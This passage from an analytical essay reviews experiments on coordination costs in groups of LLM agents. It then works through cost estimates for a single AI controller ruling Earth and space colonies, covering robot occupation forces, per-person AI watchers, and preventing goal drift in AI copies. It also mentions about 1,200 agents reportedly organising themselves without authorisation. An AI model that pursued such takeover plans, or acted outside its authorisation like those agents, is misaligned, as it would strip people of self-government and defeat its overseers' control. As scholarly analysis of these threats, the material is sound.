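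Wei Dai took a possible answer from the economist Robin Hanson. The merged company could run each division like a separate firm, and its chief would step in only for rare chances to gain from coordination. Shah replied that the divisions would no longer compete with outside firms and would survive or fail together, though he guessed that the loss was small. Wei Dai suggested keeping separate accounts and closing divisions that lost money. Shah had been assuming that each division would be a monopoly, leaving the company nothing to replace it with, but he was not sure of this.

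By the end, Shah was more convinced that disloyalty is a bigger problem than honest confusion. Wei Dai still had some doubt, because Hanson had said that people with perfectly matching values could still coordinate badly, and Dai could not find out why Hanson thought so. Hanson's divisions would let a company grow without much central control, somewhat in the way that the Qing held Mongolia by leaving it to Mongol princes, but they would not make close control any easier.

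### Rivals with the same tools

Patel borrows the economist Ronald Coase's idea that firms grow when it becomes cheaper to arrange work inside them. But AI may also make it cheaper to deal with outsiders, which would give firms less reason to grow. Goldfarb mentions Shopify, which gives small sellers logistics and analysis that only large companies used to have. He also cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well as teams without it, and a survey that found 40 percent of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by late 2024. In his view, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give no specific reason why the most advanced AI should spread less widely.

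Access to the same model does not make rivals equal, though. A café owner may be able to rent the AI that Google uses, but could not spend $100 billion on it. Patel expects data to become the main advantage, because General Motors could copy the skills of Tesla's engineers but not the millions of hours of driving that Tesla has recorded. Similarly, in Boulding's model, a flatter gradient for both sides helped the side that was stronger at home.

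Shah thought competition law would stop companies from merging into one, and worried more about governments. Wei Dai replied that countries that refused to centralise would fall behind those that did. Shah asked what, short of war, would make a less efficient country vanish. Its voters might replace the government, but countries would then be competing to please voters, which he thought was probably not too risky.

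## Coordination costs measured in groups of AI agents

The claim that copies of one AI could work together almost without loss is about future systems, but researchers can already measure how well present-day copies work together. They study agents, which are language models that repeatedly use a tool, such as a web search, read the result and decide what to do next. In nearly all the experiments, the agents in a group are copies of one model and share one goal, so none of them has a reason to take the group's resources for itself. The remaining cost is coordination overhead, which is the time, messages and errors that members of a group add by having to work together.

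### Small teams on six kinds of task

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with four kinds of team, most of them with three workers. In an independent team, the agents work alone and a program joins their answers without checking them. A centralised team has a coordinator who hands out the work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the agents discuss the problem as equals, and a hybrid team has both a coordinator and some direct discussion. The study used six sets of tasks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from small ones up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It tested 260 combinations of model, task set and single-agent or team arrangement.

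| Task | Success of a single agent | Change with an independent team | Change with a centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Crafting in a game | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

The changes are relative, so the 80.8 percent gain in finance means success rose from 34.9 to 63.1 percent. Decentralised teams did best at web research (+9.2 percent) and office work (+5.6 percent). The software and command-line results come from only 20 tasks each, too few to conclude much from the small differences.

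Financial questions are easy to divide. One agent can read the news about a merger while another reads the company's filings and a third looks at the effect on its operations. The steps of the Minecraft crafting tasks have to be done in order. To make a wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks into place and crafts the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The first two agents were unnecessary, because looking up a recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory.

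Averaged over all tasks and kinds of team, the change was −0.3 percent. The best-supported pattern is that teams help less when a single agent already does well. Once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time, adding agents tended to make results worse.

Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, taken from the agents' logs, of how much extra work their failures of coordination caused. They can't be ratios of wrong answers, since single agents already failed more than half of the tasks. Failure rates differed much less, at 63.0 percent for independent teams, 53.7 percent for centralised teams and 53.4 percent for single agents. A coordinator that checked the work therefore prevented nearly all of the additional failures, but centralised teams still did no better on average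 than single agents.

Teams of agents were also slower than a single agent. A single agent took 7.2 turns of reasoning and response per task, while an independent team took 11.4, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. Kim and colleagues estimate that the number of turns grows roughly as the number of agents to the power 1.72. If so, the cost exponent b is far above the 1.06 for Williamson's firm, and a team of ten would need about 157 turns.

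The estimate is shaky because it comes mostly from comparing single agents with teams of about three, which mixes the effects of size and organisation. Teams of three needed 11.4 turns when the agents worked independently and 26.1 when they communicated. In a smaller test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best in a team of seven, while decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer than seven agents.

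Kim and colleagues conclude that there is a hard ceiling at three or four agents, but this depends on a fixed budget. Each team had about 4,800 tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words) for reasoning, regardless of its size, so ten agents would have had 480 each. A firm usually increases its spending when it hires another worker. Messages between agents seem to have used tokens beyond this budget, since centralised teams had almost the same success rate as single agents but only a third as many successes per thousand tokens.

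### When each agent has part of the data

In an empire or a firm, different people know different things. *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this by dividing the data for a problem equally among 2 to 100 agents. The agents had to exchange enough information for all of them to give the right answer. They could send direct messages, broadcast or share files.

The 30 problems had three levels of difficulty. In the easiest problems, such as finding the largest number, one agent can collect a short result from each of the others. In the middle level, such as computing running totals, each agent mainly needs data from its neighbours. In the hardest problems, such as sorting a long list, any agent may need data from any other.

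Liu and colleagues define the relative coordination cost as the share of a single agent's success that the group loses:

coordination cost = 1 − (group's success rate / single agent's success rate)

The single agent gets all the data at once. The table shows results for GPT-OSS-120B, a model OpenAI released for anyone to download. It lists the single agent's success rate, then the group's, with the coordination cost in brackets. For the hardest problems with two agents, for example, the cost is 1 − 41/80, or about 49 percent.

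| Agents | Easiest problems | Middle level | Hardest problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7% → 82.0% (15%) | 90.0% → 62.0% (31%) | 80.0% → 41.0% (49%) |
| 10 | 76.7% → 51.3% (33%) | 73.3% → 22.0% (70%) | 60.0% → 9.0% (85%) |
| 50 | 33.3% → 18.0% (46%) | 30.0% → 6.0% (80%) | 26.7% → 0% (100%) |
| 100 | 20.0% → 10.0% (50%) | 13.3% → 5.0% (62%) | 10.0% → 0% (100%) |

The single agent also does worse in the lower rows of the table, because the amount of data grows with the number of agents. By the last rows it succeeds so rarely that a few lucky or unlucky runs could greatly change the measured coordination cost. That may be why the cost at the middle level falls from 80 to 62 percent.

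The test is also stricter than most real work. The success rate is the share of agents that end up with the right answer, so a hundred agents sorting a list must each produce the whole sorted list. In a company, it is usually enough for one person to have the final report.

The agents were quite good at deciding whom to talk to. When they had to find the largest number, they sent nearly everything to one agent without being told to, which is the best arrangement for that task. On the hardest problems, doing this hurt them because that agent received more than it could handle, as Philip II did.

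Most failures happened because an agent didn't wait for messages or because something went wrong after they arrived. In one run, an agent answered after hearing from only 28 of 100 agents. In another, 100 agents finished with 12 different answers, though 86 of them gave the same one. Of about 300 runs that Liu and colleagues classified, 37 percent involved agents answering too early, 30 percent involved agents failing to agree, and 29 percent involved agents that had all the data but miscalculated. Some runs had more than one of these problems.

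Token use grew more slowly than one might expect. Going from 2 agents to 100 multiplied the total by about 90 for DeepSeek-V3.1, 163 for GPT-OSS-120B and 70 for Qwen3-Next, the third model in the study. These figures imply that token use grew as the number of agents raised to a power between 1.1 and 1.3. The agents limited this growth by talking to a smaller share of the group. With 100 agents, each DeepSeek agent sent about 14 messages on average, too few to message each of the other 99 individually. DeepSeek's success rate meanwhile fell from 61 to 18 percent, so the number of tokens used per right answer rose much faster than the total.

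### Why longer conversations cost more

*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of one to eight agents that all saw the same question. The agents took turns speaking for three rounds, and each read the whole conversation before adding to it. One of them then gave the final answer. The models were small and large versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, both from 2024.

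With the large models, accuracy tended to rise and then fall as the group grew. A few extra agents helped by correcting one another's mistakes, but more agents repeated what others had said or led the discussion astray. With the small models, accuracy only fell as the group grew.

The number of tokens grew with the square of the number of agents, although the number of messages did not. With n agents and three rounds there are 3n messages. The second speaker reads one earlier message, the third reads two, and so on, which makes

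messages read = 3n(3n − 1)/2

Two agents write 6 messages and read 15. Eight agents write 24, which is four times as many, but read 276, more than 18 times as many. So b is close to 2 for reading and exactly 1 for writing. A coordinator could reduce the reading by sending each agent a short summary, but the summary might omit something important.

Long texts can confuse even a single language model agent. To rule out this effect, Li and colleagues padded the shorter conversations with filler until all were the same length. Qwen's accuracy in algebra still rose from 61 percent with two agents to 73 percent with four, then fell to 65 percent with eight. But each subject had only 17 questions, which the groups answered three times. The percentages correspond to 31, 37 and 33 right answers out of 51, so the fall after the peak amounts to four answers.

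The pattern is easier to believe because it also appeared with AutoGen, a system that lets agents debate more freely. Llama's accuracy in algebra in that system fell from 75 percent with four or five agents to 50 percent with six. But the paper claims an inverted U only for groups that match or beat a single agent at two or more sizes, which excludes groups that were worse than a single agent from the start.

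The kind of question also mattered. In algebra and logic, where one wrong step ruins the answer, Llama's accuracy fell by 27 percentage points as the group grew from one agent to eight. In philosophy it fell and then partly recovered in the largest groups, because enough agents repeated the right answer to outweigh a mistaken minority. Repetition would presumably have reinforced a common mistake in the same way.

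### Tokens per agent and tokens per job

The software engineer Frederick Brooks argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) looked for a similar effect when 1 to 32 AI agents built the same web application. The agents used a version of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, and the study covered eight applications, including an online shop and a library system.

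Tokens per agent fell until the team had about eight members and then rose, so the cost exponent b was below 1 for small teams and above 1 for large ones. Wu and colleagues call eight the empirical optimum, but tokens per agent is a strange measure to optimise when every team did the same job. Total tokens kept rising with team size, so a single agent used the fewest. A larger team might still be worth the extra tokens if it worked faster or better, but this experiment didn't measure speed or quality.

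Wu and colleagues point out that if all agents can talk to one another, 8 agents have 28 possible links and 32 have 496. These figures count available links, not messages sent. In their proposed design, specialists talk mainly to a coordinator, so the number of links grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents.

On five applications, this design completed 85.7 percent of the required functions, compared with 82.0 percent for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It took 214.5 seconds on average, while Claude Code took 159.7. The two apparently used similar numbers of tokens, but one entry lists more than 1,000 lines of working code from 1,174 tokens, which can't be right. The comparison mainly suggests that a coordinator can keep a team from doing worse than a good single system.

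### Hundreds or thousands of agents

Dhrif (2025), in *Reasoning-Aware Prompt Orchestration*, reports much lower overhead in far larger groups. In his system, coordination took less than 10 percent of computing time with up to 500 agents. Beyond 500 agents, the time spent reaching agreement grew faster than the number of agents.

This result is the most favorable to the view that coordination needs little overhead, but the support for it is weak. Dhrif, who works at Amazon, tested the system on 1,000 conversations that a program generated from templates. As the number of agents rose from 10 to 500, the success rate fell from 95 to 86 percent, and the chance of choosing the best agent for a task fell from 94 to 61 percent. Elsewhere in the paper, Dhrif reports that the system cut coordination overhead from 68 to 31 percent, which is hard to reconcile with a figure of less than 10 percent.

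The system passed each conversation from one specialist agent to another instead of having all 500 work as one team, and performance declined sharply after about 10 handovers. In this respect it resembled a call centre, which can hire more clerks without making each call more complicated.

Companies already run many agents on real work. In 2026, about 50 parallel workflows of AI agents ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. Porting, which means rewriting a program for another language or system, suits parallel work unusually well because the old program already shows how the parts fit together, and each workflow can check its own part against it. Agents designing a new program would have had to agree on much more. The port is good evidence that agents can finish a big job if someone can divide it cleanly.

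Anthropic says that about 30,000 agents run at once on one of its internal platforms, but we cannot tell from that number alone how many of them depend on one another. If every agent had to deal with every other, there would be about 450 million pairs. If the agents worked in separate teams of five, there would be 60,000 pairs, and doubling the number of teams would double the number of pairs.

METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents had organised themselves without authorisation, so large groups can manage some coordination that nobody planned.

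### Do stronger models coordinate better?

Most of these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, which are well behind the best ones of late 2026. A stronger model would probably solve more tasks both alone and in a team, so a better team score does not by itself show that the coordination cost has fallen. Suppose a single agent's success rate doubles from 40 to 80 percent. If the team's rate also doubles, from 30 to 60 percent, the coordination cost is still 25 percent of the single agent's rate. If the team reaches 75 percent, the cost has dropped to about 6 percent.

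The main analysis by Kim and colleagues can't distinguish between these, because it assigns each kind of team the same overhead regardless of which model the team uses. But they also tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, on the web research tasks, and the averages can be compared with those of the nine earlier models.

| Web research | Nine earlier models | Three newer models |
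|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 31.8% | 38.3% |
| Independent team | about 21% | 37.0% |
| Centralised team | 31.9% | 46.7% |
| Decentralised team | 34.7% | 46.0% |

Single agents improved by about a fifth and centralised teams by nearly half, so the newer models seem to have done more than raise the single-agent baseline. Independent teams, whose members never talk to one another, improved most of all, so better communication is not the whole reason.

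The gains also varied a lot between models. The best team beat a single agent by 6.7 percent with GPT-5.2, but by about 40 percent with each of the Gemini models. GPT-5.2 was the best of the three alone, so a team had less room to improve on it. The comparison covers one kind of task and 100 questions, and the earlier group included several small, weak models. The statistical model that Kim and colleagues had built to predict which kind of team works best incorrectly predicted hybrid teams for each of the three newer systems.

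Similarly, Li and colleagues found that only the larger models benefited from working with other agents. In Liu and colleagues' tests, many failures were mistakes that a better model should make less often, such as answering before the data had arrived or getting a sum wrong. Stronger models therefore seem likely to lower the overhead to some extent. A convincing test would measure the coordination cost of several generations of models on the same tasks.

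Some of the overhead, such as reading a long group conversation, does not depend on the agents' skill. A task whose steps must be done in order gains little from extra agents. A stronger model may also make the team unnecessary, because one agent can do the whole job. Central control would then work well for problems that one agent can handle, but not for those where the information is too large or too scattered.

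These findings count against the idea that shared aims would remove most of the losses from working together. Groups of agents with the same or nearly the same aims often lost a large part of what one agent could do, and honest confusion was enough to cause this. None of the experiments tested agents that exchange their internal states directly instead of writing messages. Patel expects future copies to do this, and Kim and colleagues think it could change the results.

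Kim and colleagues also tested centralised teams that mixed strong and weak models from the same company. Somewhat surprisingly, teams with a weak coordinator and strong workers did better than teams with a strong coordinator and weak workers. This was true for all three companies, although the gap was only two to five questions in a hundred.

The experiments are weaker evidence about governing people. Nearly all the tasks had a right answer or a list of requirements that someone had fixed in advance, and every agent accepted the goal, whereas people under one government often do not accept a common goal. An operator can also restart an agent that goes wrong, which a government cannot do with a province.

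## One AI controller for a planet, or for several

Suppose an AI governs a region of one million people and aims to govern all eight billion people on Earth. Most figures for such a system have to be assumptions.

A single AI controller for the planet would first have to defeat or absorb every other government, including the nine with nuclear weapons. *How to Make the Future Better* describes a way to avoid much of the fighting. A country or company with a temporary technological lead could take unclaimed resources in the solar system, which might give it a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth, and then outgrow everyone else. Its rivals would probably see this coming and might attack before it finished. Even if nobody opposed the takeover, the AI would still have to spend resources on governing.

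### What the whole Earth would cost

Going from one million people to eight billion makes the domain 8,000 times as large, so cost per head rises by a factor of 8,000^(b − 1), where b is the cost exponent. An exponent of 1.05 is close to the 1.06 for Williamson's firm, and 1.2 is in the middle of the range for token use in Liu and colleagues' groups of agents. World income is about $14,000 per person a year. Suppose the AI can spend $1,500 of that on control.

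| Cost exponent b | Rise in cost per head, from 1 million to 8 billion people | Highest starting cost per head at which the AI can afford the Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.6 times | $957 |
| 1.2 | 6.0 times | $249 |
| 1.5 | 89 times | $17 |
| 2 | 8,000 times | $0.19 |

Earth has only eight billion people, so an AI with a low enough starting cost can afford to control all of them even if the exponent, b, is above 1. If b is 1.2, an AI that spends $200 per person in its first region spends about $1,200 per person on the whole Earth, which it can afford. If it starts at $300 per person, it runs out of money at 3.1 billion people.

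A controller that ruled everyone would also save on defence. Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2024, or around $340 per person, and a controller with no foreign enemies could spend much of that on internal control. But Alesina and Spolaore's work on defence suggests that regions have less reason to stay in a union when nobody outside threatens them.

### Robots, roads and electricity

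NATO had one soldier for every 40 inhabitants in Kosovo. Occupying the Earth at that ratio would require 200 million robots, about ten times the number of soldiers now on active duty worldwide. If each robot cost $20,000 a year, including power, repairs and replacement, the force would cost $4 trillion a year, or $500 per person. If each robot used a kilowatt on average, the force would use about 6 percent of the world's electricity.

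An AI could lower these costs by designing better robots and running the factories without paying wages. It could send the software for a million robots by cable, but it would have to move the robots themselves by ship and lorry, and the harbours and mountain roads that Wohlstetter described would slow robots as they slowed armies. If each region built and charged its own robots, b for force would be close to 1. The cost per person could still be too high. At the ratio Russia used in Chechnya, one soldier for every 11 people, it would be about $1,800, more than the whole budget.

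### Loyal watchers

Forethought's paper *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that a government with overwhelming power and reliably loyal AIs could keep its goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

In their most extreme arrangement short of killing everyone, a separate loyal AI watches each person all the time. In 2022, renting computer chips that might match a human brain cost about $10 an hour, so a watcher would cost $87,600 a year, about six times the average income. They cite estimates that the price of computing falls between 6-fold and 300-fold in a decade. After ten years at the slow rate, a watcher would cost $14,600 a year, about the average income, which makes the plan impossible. At the fast rate, a watcher would cost $292 a year, and the watchers and the 200 million robots together would cost about $790 per person. Because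 each person needs one watcher, the total cost of watchers grows in proportion to population (an exponent of 1) at either rate, so only the cost per person matters.

Finnveden and colleagues doubt that a government would need this much surveillance. It would have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or escaping into space, but it could ignore much of what they did otherwise. They worry most about hacking, because one successful attack might do more damage in a world with a single centre of control.

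The watchers also need supervision. If the premises about loyal copies hold, copying should reduce this burden more than any other, because a single boss could be in many places at once. Storing the boss's goals without errors also takes fairly little computation. Reliable computing takes a number of operations proportional to w × log(w), where w is the amount of work. If w grows 8,000-fold from 10^20 operations, the computation needed per unit of work rises by only about 20 percent.

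Learning is riskier, because an AI's goals may change as it learns about the world. Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting working copies often, running an unchanged original to judge hard cases, and having several copies vote. If each of five copies has an independent 1 percent chance of having drifted, the chance that a majority have drifted is about 1 in 100,000. But an argument that persuades one copy will probably persuade the others, and then the vote does not help. A very cautious government could forbid its AIs to think about such arguments, or could stop technological progress altogether. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution could probably prevent any drift it wanted to prevent, but say they cannot rule out every source of it.

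Loyalty would not prevent the honest confusion that seriously hampers present-day groups of agents. Finnveden and colleagues allow that loyal AIs might still need markets, because prices carry information. If they do, Hayek's argument for markets would partly hold even without selfishness.

### A separate policy for each person

Earlier rulers depended on the people they ruled. The Qing needed peasants to pay taxes, and the British needed Indian clerks. If AIs did all the essential work, people could not hurt the controller just by refusing to work, so it could tolerate much more disobedience. This would help only a controller with modest aims, because one that wanted to ban alcohol or assign jobs would still need billions of people to comply every day.

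Alesina and Spolaore assume that everyone in a country gets the same policy, but an AI that knew people well might offer one family religious schools and low taxes, and its neighbours secular schools and generous pensions. In the earlier example, the efficient number of countries was four. If tailoring removed nine tenths of the disagreement, a single world state would be most efficient, with an average cost per person of 1.3, compared with 1.4 for two states. Yet about 59 percent of people would be better off with two states and would vote for them, because they live farther from the middle of the line and a second state would reduce their losses from disagreement by more than it raised their taxes.

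Some policies have to be the same for everyone. Two religious groups cannot both control the same shrine, and everybody would be ruled by the same AI, which might be what many of them objected to most. People also care about what their neighbours may do. Someone who thinks abortion is murder will not be satisfied with being free to avoid it themselves. If the AI set taxes according to people's wishes, they would also have a reason to lie about what they wanted.

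Tailoring would therefore probably reduce the level of the cost more than its exponent, because each annexation would still add people with different preferences on the shared questions. The Earth's finite population also limits this cost, because the AI would have nobody left to annex once it governed everybody.

It could also change what people want, which would remove the disagreement without giving anyone what they had originally wanted. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that the citizens of a future dictatorship would probably support it, because the dictator would have designed them to. A ruler who knew that nobody would ever rebel would not need surveillance. Designing citizens to be loyal might work for new AIs, and perhaps for future children, but it would do little about the eight billion people already alive unless the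 ruler could also alter their minds.

### How long light takes

Light needs about 0.13 seconds to travel to the far side of the Earth and back. Signals in glass fibre travel about a third slower. To a mind that thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person, 0.13 seconds would feel like about two minutes.

| Place | Light time, one way | Exchange of messages | How long the exchange feels to a mind 1,000 times faster |
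|---|---|---|---|
| Far side of the Earth | 0.07 seconds | 0.13 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Moon | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds | 43 minutes |
| Mars at its farthest | 22 minutes | 44 minutes | 31 days |
| Pluto | about 5 hours | about 10 hours | 14 months |
| Nearest star | 4.2 years | 8.5 years | 8,500 years |

The faster an AI thinks, the longer a message over the same distance seems to take. A message to Mars can therefore feel as if it takes 15 days, about as long as a letter took from Madrid to Brussels under Philip II.

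Whether this delay matters depends on how quickly the governed can act. A riot that lasts an hour leaves time for about 27,000 exchanges with the far side of the Earth, so delay would not hinder ruling people there. But a rebel AI as fast as the controller would get the equivalent of two minutes to plan before an order could arrive. On Mars it would get the equivalent of a month, so the controller would need a local copy authorized to act alone.

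Military force travels between planets much more slowly than light. With present rockets, a trip to Mars takes six to nine months, and good launch opportunities come about every 26 months. If a colony there rebelled just after one had passed, it might be nearly three years before anything arrived from Earth to stop it.

### Colonies that may not stay loyal

Expanding into space would also remove the limit on population that kept the cost of controlling the Earth manageable. If the population grew a billionfold along with the energy supply, cost per head would rise by a further factor of 2.8 if b is 1.05, or 63 if b is 1.2.

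Daniel Deudney, an international relations scholar, argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that people should not settle space on a large scale. He expects independent worlds to fight total wars, partly because the technology for moving asteroids would let them drop one on an enemy. He also expects settlers to evolve into separate species, which would make the wars more likely. A government of the whole Earth would have no outside enemies to arm against. Once there were colonies, it would be only "one of many world governments", with a reason to arm itself and repress its own people.

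Some reviewers think Deudney exaggerates. In *Dark Skies* (2023), Bayesian Investor doubts that separate species would make biological war a new danger, since smallpox devastated the Americas without any difference in species, and thinks the speed at which defences improve matters more. The Space Review argues that a strong society of settlers near Earth could turn some threats to human survival into lesser catastrophes. Neither point shows whether the worlds would obey one ruler.

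In *Brightening the Skies*, the planetary scientist Crawford (2022) uses Deudney's own idea of "effective distance", the time a message takes to travel between two places. By this measure, the solar system is smaller than the thirteen American states were in 1787, when a letter from New Hampshire to Georgia might have taken weeks. Crawford concludes that a federal government could work across the solar system if colonies belonged to it from the start.

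His comparison is fair for messages between people, but it leaves out the time force takes to travel and fits a fast AI less well. The United States had telegraphs and railways in 1861 and still had a civil war, which Crawford attributes to a dispute over slavery that the constitution had left unresolved. A federation of planets could also begin with an unresolved dispute.

Finnveden and colleagues argue that colonies can remain faithful without ever communicating if every expedition carries AIs with the same stable goals. If two colonies met after a million years, they could settle any differences by a procedure both had carried from the start.

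Deudney writes largely about human settlers and their descendants, who change over time, whereas Finnveden and colleagues write largely about AI copies built not to change. If a controller let people emigrate, they would take Earth's disagreements with them, which is one reason Finnveden and colleagues expect it to forbid unauthorised space travel.

Copies might also diverge. If each of 1,000 colonies has a 99.9 percent chance of keeping its goals, the chance that all of them do is only 37 percent. Finnveden and colleagues would prefer one central authority to interpret the goals, as far as the speed of light allows, because separate interpreters could drift apart and come into conflict. This would work poorly even at the nearest star, where a colony would wait more than eight years for an answer about how to apply its instructions.

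If a colony drifts, the outcome depends on whether attack or defence is easier. Law & Liberty's *Should We Boldly Go?*, a review of Deudney's book, reports that he expects attackers to have an extreme advantage. MacAskill thinks star systems may strongly favour defenders. Both could be right, because colonies around one star are close enough to throw asteroids at each other, while an attacker from another star has to cross light-years.

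A single ruler is insecure whether defence or attack is easier. If defence is easy, the centre cannot retake a colony that stops obeying. The centre can retake it if attack is easy, but the colony can also destroy the centre. In Boulding's terms, a steep loss-of-strength gradient between the stars would make each colony unconditionally viable, so the controller would depend entirely on the loyalty it had built into the colonies before they left.

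*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) puts the limit of conquest at one light-lifetime, the distance light travels during a ruler's life, which is about 80 light-years for a human. An AI that did not age would have no such limit, but its orders would still take decades or centuries to arrive. The paper predicts that distant colonies will become separate civilisations with a common origin.

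Because the universe is expanding, messages sent across the greatest distances never arrive. According to *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022), a civilisation that spreads between galaxies at more than about 26 percent of the speed of light can never hear from most of its final territory. Its founders could set the goals of those distant colonies but would never learn whether the colonies pursued them.

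In *Against the Empire*, the astronomer Ćirković (2008) thinks advanced civilisations will mostly stay compact, because delay, limited bandwidth and noise make them less efficient beyond some size. He also doubts that minds without biological urges would want to spread. But a controller that stayed at home would have to keep everyone else there too, since anyone who left could build a rival beyond its reach.
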